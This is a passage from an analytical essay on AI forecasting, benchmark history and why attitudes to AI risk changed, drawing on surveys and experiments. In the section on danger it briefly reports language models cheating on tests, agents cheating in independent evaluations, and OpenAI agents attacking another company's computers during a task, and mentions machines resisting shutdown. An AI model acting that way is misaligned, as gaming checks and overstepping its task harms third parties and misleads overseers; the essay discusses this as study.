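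P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The last factor compares how likely the success was if H is true with how likely it was if H is false. With fast enough chips, IBM was going to beat Kasparov whether or not search leads to general intelligence, so for Deep Blue this factor is close to 1 and the victory is hardly evidence for H. The evidence is stronger when one method succeeds at speech recognition, image recognition, Go and translation within a few years. Suppose this had a 50% chance of happening if neural networks lead to general AI, and a 10% chance if they don't. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 (10%) that they do should then move to 5 to 9 (about 36%). These figures are invented, and Dreyfus would have chosen others, but his objection is much stronger against a single success than against a series of successes by the same method.

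Critics of AI have made bad forecasts too. In 1968 Seymour Papert, who wrote a book with Minsky on the limits of simple neural networks, published *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a mocking reply to one such critic. Papert singled out Dreyfus's argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported a robot arm that won 13 of its 29 table tennis matches against people.

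Mitchell, the computer scientist who had studied under Hofstadter, counted the first-step fallacy as one of four fallacies in thinking about AI. The second is assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. The third is giving programs and tests misleading names. By 2021 machines had beaten people on tests named after reading comprehension and language understanding, but Mitchell argued that the tests covered only narrow versions of those skills and that machines could often score well through shortcuts. The fourth is assuming that intelligence can exist without a body.

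Ngo (2021), in an online reply to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the first of these hard to assess because Mitchell had discussed it only briefly. Ngo agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game *StarCraft*, and tasks with little. But one of Mitchell's examples of the fallacy was a description of GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence, and Ngo thought GPT-3 was such a step because it could pick up a new task from a few examples. Ngo's point is a good one, because neither Deep Blue nor AlexNet could do this, and this is the difference that matters for the third premise.

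Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises a related criticism by Brooks, that people confuse performance with competence. If a stranger says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume that the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people eat Frisbees. In 2017 a program could label the photograph without knowing any of this. Language models can now answer all these questions, but Brooks's warning is still useful because a model can write as fluently as a lawyer and still cite court cases that do not exist.

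### The ball and the table

Both sides of this argument have used Selman's example of a ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". Here "it" refers to the table, but replacing "Styrofoam" with "steel" makes "it" refer to the ball.

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz) defines a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences like this, which differ in only one or two words and have opposite answers. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU and had published an early example. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a set of them as a better test of understanding than the Turing test. Pairing the sentences keeps simple tricks from working. For instance, a program that always chooses the nearest noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

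A program that answered by rules would need to know that a heavy object can break a weak one, that Styrofoam is weak and steel is strong, and that "because" introduces an explanation of the crash. Other schemas need facts about suitcases, sacks of potatoes or college fees. Lenat's Cyc project had spent decades writing down such facts.

For several years hardly anyone made progress. The only contest, held in July 2016, used 60 somewhat easier pronoun problems, and the best entry scored 58%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that on a standard set of 273 sentences, one system reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another reached 90.1% that November. People score about 95%.

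The successful systems were language models. Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google had published a simple version of the method in 2018. The program replaces "it" with each noun in turn and compares two probabilities:

P("was made of Styrofoam" | "... because the table")

P("was made of Styrofoam" | "... because the ball")

The program then picks the noun that makes the rest of the sentence more probable. Nobody gives it facts about Styrofoam, so whatever it has learned about the material comes from predicting text. Trinh and Le's system scored only about 64%, but larger models with some extra training on similar puzzles scored much higher.

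Kocijan and his co-authors, three of whom had helped create or promote the challenge, concluded that solving it did not show common sense. Of the 273 sentences, 37 were too easy because simple word associations, such as the one between "roof" and "repaired", reveal the answer. But a program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these associations can't explain a score of 90%.

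Two other objections are more serious. The sentences had been on the web for years, so the models' training data might have included them. The scoring was also lenient because it gave credit for getting only one sentence in a pair right. Random guessing gets an average of 50% of sentences right but only 25% of complete pairs. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for problems like these, the models' scores dropped significantly.

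In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the organisers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, predicting that it would lead clever engineers to find brute-force techniques for this one kind of puzzle without solving the problem of understanding. This was a fair criticism, since he made it before any machine had passed the test. He was right that a machine could pass without general common sense, but he expected tricks specific to the puzzle, and the method that worked was general. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 88% without being trained specifically on schemas, and it could also translate and write simple programs. OpenAI found many of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, but leaving those schemas out of the test lowered the score by less than three points.

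The schemas therefore give the third premise some support. Experts had chosen a task that seemed to require broad knowledge, and a system trained only to predict text learned to do it along with many other things. But the schemas also show the risk of judging general ability by a single test. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues still pointed to language models that gave nonsensical answers and robots that understood very little of their surroundings.

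### Cars and radiologists

Other narrow successes led to forecasts that came true late or not at all. Mitchell collected several about driverless cars. In 2015 the *Guardian* predicted that people would become permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. In 2016 *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have more than a million within a year.

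Brooks describes the state of self-driving cars in 2026 in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and other posts from that year. He had first seen a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987. Waymo, the American leader, carried passengers in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It had permission for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Remote staff still helped cars that got into trouble, for example by telling one to ignore a traffic light during a power cut, and in May 2026 Waymo temporarily stopped using freeways after several safety incidents.

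Most of the work in automating driving turned out to lie in the last fraction of a per cent of situations. A car that handled 99.9% of miles correctly would still make about 13 mistakes in 13,000 miles, which is roughly the distance an American drives in a year. The 2015 forecasters had seen impressive demonstrations and assumed a finished product would soon follow.

Geoffrey Hinton made a different mistake in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016 and used AI to help them. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and was thinking only of reading images. Radiologists also choose which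 scans to do, talk to patients and advise other doctors, so a machine that reads images well takes over only part of the job.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a general explanation for such delays. A new method must first become a useful product, and people must then change how they work to benefit from it. Factory owners took about 40 years to get much out of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Brooks similarly thinks that even software typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely, and that a technology takes more than 50 years to reshape the economy.

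Software that runs on computers people already own may spread faster than this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. A year later, the figure was $30.4 billion with Elon Musk's company xAI included. Even if slow adoption delays AI's effect on most people's lives, machines could still become broadly competent quite soon. Someone can therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about factories and still accept the third premise.

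### Theorems and housework

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how much the count of primes below a given number can differ from a simple estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

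The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

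Alpöge did much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis himself. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler problem towards the real one, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Brooks had written, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quoted in January 2025, that AI was not on the verge of replacing scientists, and strictly speaking he is still right. But Claude is a language model that people also use to write letters and computer code, and it helped to solve a problem that had gone unsolved for 167 years. This is much better evidence of breadth than success by a program that only does mathematics would be.

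In 2021 Mitchell said that self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions, all long promised, had proved harder to build than people expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year, and driverless taxis now operate in several cities, with help. Housekeeping robots have not arrived. In mid-2026 Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could navigate the steps and clutter of almost any American home, or of one that could reliably help an old person out of bed. He has a commercial interest in robots but also experience, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

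The third premise has largely come true for work with text, code and mathematics, though models still make mistakes there that a careful person would not. It has not come true for manual work, a contrast that fits Moravec's paradox. If general AI means a system that can do most cognitive tasks, it looks close. HLMI as the AI Impacts surveys define it could still be far off, because it includes every physical task.

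### How forecasters have done

Forecasts collected in advance are a useful check on anecdotes about driverless cars and Winograd schemas, which are easy to select. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four tests. One test, MATH, consisted of competition problems for secondary school students, and the best model at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50%. On a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored about 67%. They were slightly too optimistic on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

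Forecasters did better in a later survey. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe how they asked 421 people what would happen by the end of 2025. Most of those who answered were fairly new to AI, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

| | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
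| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

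The FrontierMath forecast looks extremely accurate partly because the survey stayed open until 20 January 2025, after OpenAI had announced in December that its o3 model scored 24%. Binksmith and colleagues report that this score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, so their forecast for the year proved too low within weeks.

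Accurate forecasts of test scores may also be weak evidence about general AI. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later, but were about as accurate overall. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests leave out. On OSWorld, for example, the best system had matched computer science students' score of 72.4% by the end of 2025, but the tasks took those students about two minutes each, and few jobs consist of such short tasks.

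The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", has tried to forecast the whole path to machines that do AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automation of programming at a leading company from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as he had thought. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

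Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, which tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, they calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, so that a year of progress would take about seven months. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

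If they are right, the second premise is stronger than Sutton's version, because AI systems would help improve the methods, along with more chips and data. But the revision relies heavily on one organisation's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the total acceleration. The team's methods also give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Having been so surprised in November, the team could be surprised again, in either direction.

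Across these cases, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests and overestimated its progress in cars and hospitals. This is partly because a developer can cheaply try a new model on a test thousands of times, while a mistake on the road may kill someone. AI research is closer to running tests than to driving, although experiments with large models are slow and expensive.

### Waiting for an alarm

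In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", about people who say they will worry when general AI is closer. He began with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone who hears it knows that nobody will laugh at them for leaving, and that no event would give people the same assurance about general AI in time.

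Yudkowsky described a panel at which eminent researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one of them chose Winograd schemas. Programs then scored 50–60%, and the panelist was confident they would not reach 80 or 90%. By Yudkowsky's account, the forecast had about a year left when he wrote the essay. It came true, but systems passed 90% within about a year after the deadline.

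Later events support part of Yudkowsky's argument. ChatGPT persuaded many researchers to bring forward their predicted dates for general AI, and it became respectable to talk about human extinction, but LeCun and others looked at the same systems and were not alarmed. Yudkowsky's essay gives a reason to distrust confident claims that general AI is remote, but the lack of an agreed alarm is not evidence that it is near, because there would also be no alarm if it were a century away.

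### From competence to danger

The fourth premise needs separate evidence. Neither AlexNet nor AlphaGo could have resisted correction, so their success does not show whether a more capable system would.

Mitchell doubted the usual stories about dangerous machines because she thought they wrongly assumed that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see what people meant. In Stuart Russell's example, a superintelligent system that controls the climate is told to bring carbon dioxide back to its old level and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell wrote that intelligence in people seems to be closely tied to emotions, desires and an understanding of the world, and that nobody knows whether it can be separated from them.

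This is a good objection to the idea that a machine would misunderstand its instructions, but a machine could understand them perfectly and still do something else, just as a tax evader usually knows what the law means. Current language models can explain in detail why cheating on a test is wrong, and some of them cheat anyway when the goal is a high score. Another reply to Mitchell's paper pointed out that a machine with emotions would not necessarily be safer than one without.

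Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on how companies introduce technology. They expect that a system which follows orders in absurdly literal ways would fail at small jobs first, and that nobody would then trust it with large ones. Careful organisations do behave this way, and it has worked fairly well for aircraft and medicines. It worked less well in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers while doing a task. The agents were capable of this before OpenAI had found out that they would do it.

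However, dangerous behaviour does not seem to increase automatically with ability. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report from December on independent tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than rivals' agents. These two companies make some of the most capable models, so how a developer trains and tests a system must matter as well as how capable it is. *The Wire* also cites a report that Anthropic had delayed training its next model because of concerns about safety and self-improvement.

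The record therefore supports the first two premises well and the third in part, but it does not settle the fourth. More capable agents can do more damage when they misbehave, which is a reason to take the danger seriously. How often they will misbehave depends on training methods that developers are still working out, and it can't be determined from the number of theorems AI has proved.

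## What caused the change in attitudes?

People do not always form opinions about AI for the reasons that would justify those opinions. At least six things could have changed attitudes, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to find if it mattered |
|---|---|
| Better results | Opinions change soon after surprising advances, first among people who follow the research |
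| Personal use | Opinions change once people can try a system, and change more among users |
| Money and company publicity | Opinions follow spending, and company staff sound surer in public than in private |
| Warnings from prominent people | Fear of danger rises soon after the warnings |
| Exposure to arguments | People who hear the case for danger become more worried, whatever AI can do at the time |
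| New people in the field | Averages change although individuals do not |

### The order of events

No single breakthrough started the change. Fast and Horvitz found that the *New York Times* began writing much more about AI in late 2009, three years before AlexNet. Hinton's students had begun their speech recognition work at Microsoft that summer, but hardly anyone outside the field knew about it.

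The famous warnings came later still. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, describes a series of them between 2014 and 2018 by people eminent in other fields, and places them after AI's technical revival. A University of Nottingham blog notes that the Hollywood film *Transcendence* inspired the article that Hawking, Russell and others published in May 2014. By that December the media were "buzzing" with talk of an existential threat, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). These warnings can't have caused the earlier rise in coverage, or vision researchers' switch to deep networks, which was mostly complete by 2013.

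Warnings from famous people also seem to have had little effect on the public. Europeans' opinion of robots worsened only gradually between 2012 and 2017, whereas Americans' concern about AI jumped within a year of ChatGPT's release. The comparison is rough because the questions and countries differ, but it suggests that such warnings do not frighten the public much when there is no new system for people to try.

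Researchers' forecasts have a different pattern. Grace's first report on the 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave a preliminary date of 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), compared with 2061 in 2016. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. If it had stayed at about 45 years, the date would have moved to 2067. Instead, the date stayed roughly the same, as would be expected if progress had been about as fast as researchers expected. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years earlier.

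That jump could be a response to better results, to personal use or to the public warnings of 2023. The warnings were mostly about danger, so if they had persuaded researchers, estimates of the danger should have risen. But in the survey, the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%, and only the forecast dates changed. This is consistent with researchers reacting to what the new systems could do.

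It also counts against an explanation that Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, gave in 2023. In an article excerpted by The Living Library, she said there was no more evidence of existential risk than in 1950, and that "ghost stories are contagious". If fear had spread this way, researchers' estimates of the danger should have risen too.

It is much harder to tell from the dates what changed the public's attitudes. Pew polled people in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and again in summer 2023. ChatGPT's rapid spread, the pause letter and the statement on extinction all came between the two polls. Concern rose by a similar amount in every age group. Young people usually take up new software first, so if personal use had been the main cause, their concern would probably have risen more than other people's. News coverage may therefore have mattered more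 than personal use. But this evidence is indirect, and nobody seems to have surveyed the same people before and after they first used a chatbot.

### What headlines do

Experiments can show whether warnings change minds, because the researcher decides who sees them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned some people to read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

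The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6–7% of the distance between the ends of the scale. Newspaper readers see far more than five headlines, so the effect could add up. The experiments did not follow people over time, so it could also fade within a day.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the complaint that such warnings distract people from harms AI is already doing. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The correction was necessary because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all were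 false. In the third and largest experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact slightly higher, but chance could easily explain the difference. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

The result is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result does not show whether funders and regulators are distracted. Their budgets are limited, so money they spend on one concern is not available for the other.

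Warnings about extinction may not be the most effective. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of them work for a campaign group that wants the public to demand regulation, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work. Their finding fits the polls, in which the best-documented recent rise is in fear of losing jobs.

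### Hearing the whole argument

A headline gives hardly any reasons for concern about AI, but on 11 March 2026 about 180 people at Harvard heard those reasons discussed for an hour. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

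Kestin and Soares asked people before and after a public event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both times. Of these, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. People who had known little about the subject changed their answers most.

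| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

An argument should most affect people who have not heard it before, so the pattern makes sense. But no comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares. People were also asked how familiar they had been with the topic only at the end. Those who had just learned a lot may have decided they had known very little before, which would exaggerate the pattern.

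The audience had also chosen to attend an event about extinction. Before it began, people who knew little about the arguments gave estimates about as high as people who knew them well, so something other than detailed knowledge had probably worried the newcomers.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for a similar link among 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he contacted. He asked how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", which refers to Bostrom's point that almost any goal leads a machine to seek resources and resist shutdown. Most (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

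The correlation is weak, since squaring it shows that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. It may also come largely from one small group. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know such terms professionally. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.57 for "catastrophic risks are overstated", compared with 3.27 for academics. From these figures, the correlation between being a safety researcher and holding that belief is about −0.42. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, the group would by itself produce a correlation of

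−0.42 × 0.5 = −0.21

even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else. And people who are already worried are more likely to become safety researchers and learn the vocabulary.

Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly gave each expert one of four short readings, including a passage by Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI and a magazine article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect.

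Arguments can change some minds, at least briefly and among people willing to listen. But arguments alone cannot explain when attitudes changed, because I. J. Good had already published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965.

### Laboratories and universities

If better results change minds, the people who see the results first should be the most convinced. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research. Seven worked at the leading companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

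Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as getting a machine to recognise an original idea before anyone knows whether it will succeed. They were also more likely to doubt that progress would become explosive. One doctoral student said that in universities people who raise the subject risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss it.

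*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports three explanations from its interviewees. First, people who believe in the technology go to work for the companies. Second, employees see systems exceed expectations months before outsiders can. Third, the companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Only the second explanation is about better results. The mixed views of the four former employees don't help much, because they may have left over their doubts or developed them afterwards.

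The interviews are a poor guide to how common these views are. Field and his colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion", and recruited others through personal contacts. Larger surveys do not show the same division. Karanam reports that in the UCL survey, about the same share of researchers in universities and industry named existential risk as their main worry. In Field's own survey of 111 experts, industry staff were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. "Industry" there covers much more than a handful of leading companies, so the division may be real but confined to those companies.

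### The certainty trough

Sociologists noticed long before this that closeness to a technology affects confidence in it in complicated ways. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) called it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to be the most confident and the ignorant to be fearful. In his study of nuclear missile guidance, people closely involved in producing knowledge about the missiles' accuracy were often less sure of it than people who only relied on that knowledge. The strongest doubts came from outsiders who favoured something else, such as Barry Goldwater, the 1964 presidential candidate, who wanted more bombers. On a graph against distance from the work, uncertainty starts fairly high, dips for the people who rely on the technology (the "certainty trough") and rises again for the outsiders.

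Harry Collins, who spent decades studying gravitational-wave physicists, describes a related idea as "distance lends enchantment." In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he says that the further people are from scientific work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks to them. So outsiders may be more certain than insiders that the work is right, or that it is wrong.

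The interviews do not fit the trough well. The theory predicts that company researchers, who are closest to the work, should be less certain than people one step away, but they were more confident about the path ahead than academics were. A defender could classify company staff as believers in a plan, since nobody has yet built an AI that fully automates AI research, and academics as outsiders with other loyalties. The theory would then fit, but only because the defender assigned the positions after seeing the answers. Myanna Lahsen had similar trouble telling producers from users when she studied climate modellers, and she found that modellers sometimes noticed fewer of their models' faults than some users did.

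The evidence fits Collins's idea somewhat better. At Harvard, confidence rose most among people who had known little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for everyone. In Field's survey, the safety researchers had the most extreme average on most statements and knew slightly less than others about standard machine learning methods. But they are also closest to research on AI's dangers, so whether they count as distant depends on whether distance is measured from that research or from machine learning.

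O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the full report of the UCL survey, write that their results support "distance lends enchantment". The great variety of worries they found among researchers is weak support, since people can disagree with each other while each is completely certain. A survey they cite, by Luye Bao and two co-authors, is more relevant. AI scientists were more likely than the public to see both high risks and high benefits in AI (41% compared with 21%), but they were also more likely to be simply positive (21% compared with 4%).

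### Money and reputations

AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) attributes these partly to opportunism and partly to the researchers' worldviews. Companies now have much more to gain from such predictions. A startup founder told Field and his colleagues that the big AI companies need to raise "another $20 billion every year", which means managing investors' expectations. Warning that a product might end the world can help with this, because it makes the product sound powerful.

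If the warnings were only a sales pitch, company staff should sound less convinced when speaking anonymously. Field and his colleagues promised anonymity, and the staff still described regular, serious discussions of self-improving AI. This makes a deliberate pitch less likely, though high salaries may have made sincere beliefs easier to hold.

Commercial interest does not reliably predict what a company's leaders will say about AI risk. In 2023, Sam Altman and others signed the statement on extinction, but Yann LeCun of Meta called such talk "preposterously ridiculous" and Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time". O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%) and to think that the public worries too much.

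Sceptics and safety groups have interests too. An academic who takes self-improving AI seriously may lose colleagues' respect, and one company researcher thought such academics could also lose funding. Soares was promoting a book and leads an institute devoted to the danger he described. A fellowship programme that includes safety researchers paid for Field's survey. Scientific American reported criticism that the AI Impacts survey may lean towards alarm. O'Donovan's centre studies responsible innovation, and its paper recommends attending to present harms. These interests are good reasons to check how each group chose its questions and sample, but they don't show who is right.

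Money has probably changed attitudes mostly through the other causes. It paid for the computing power behind the better results and for free public access to chatbots, and it attracted researchers from universities. Advertising and publicity could plausibly have changed many opinions on their own, but this is untested.

### New people in the field

A field's average opinion can change because its membership changes. Before 2012 many people who worked on neural networks avoided the label "AI". By 2015 they were among the best-known AI researchers, so a poll of the field would have reached different people in 2005 and 2015. This could explain part of the long-term change in attitudes, but no survey measured this effect.

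The arrival of new researchers cannot explain much of the jump after ChatGPT. Suppose a quarter of the researchers who answered the 2023 survey were new to the field, and everyone else still expected HLMI in 2060. To bring the average forward by 13 years, the newcomers' dates would have had to average 2008, 52 years earlier than everyone else's. Even if half were new, their dates would have had to average 2034. These figures are approximate because the surveys average probability curves, not dates. Most of the change must have come from people who gave earlier dates than they would have given in 2022.

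Surveys also define AI researchers differently, which affects comparisons between them. AI Impacts sampled only from leading AI venues, whereas the UCL team sampled from a public server that also hosts papers by scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Someone who uses AI to sort telescope images has less reason to have thought about general AI.

### How to separate the causes

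Better results from AI systems are the best-supported cause of the change in researchers' forecasts. Warnings and arguments have measurable effects on the public, but these effects are small or were measured in unusual audiences. Personal use of AI is a plausible cause of the change in both groups. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) hypothesizes that closeness to AI, knowledge of it and media coverage all shape how people see it.

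Nobody could divide the change neatly between these causes, even with perfect data, because some of them multiply each other's effects. Suppose people fear AI only if they believe both that general AI is near and that it would be hard to control. Suppose also that better AI results raise the share who hold the first belief from 10% to 50%, and arguments raise the share who hold the second from 20% to 40%. If the beliefs are independent, the share who fear AI rises by 18 percentage points, from 2% to 20%. Results alone would have raised it by 8 points and arguments alone by 2, so the other 8 points required both. Hinton's views changed in a similar way. He had accepted the argument for danger by 2015 but became alarmed only when he thought the danger was near.

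Better data could settle several open questions. Monthly polls of the same people, with a record of when each first used a chatbot and what news they read, would separate the effect of personal use from that of warnings. Researchers could repeat the Harvard event with people chosen at random, give half of them a talk on something else, and question everyone again after six months. To find out why company staff and academics differ, someone could interview researchers before they join a leading company and again a year later. If recruits already expect an intelligence explosion, selection explains the gap. If they come to expect one only after they join, the cause is either the results or the company's culture.
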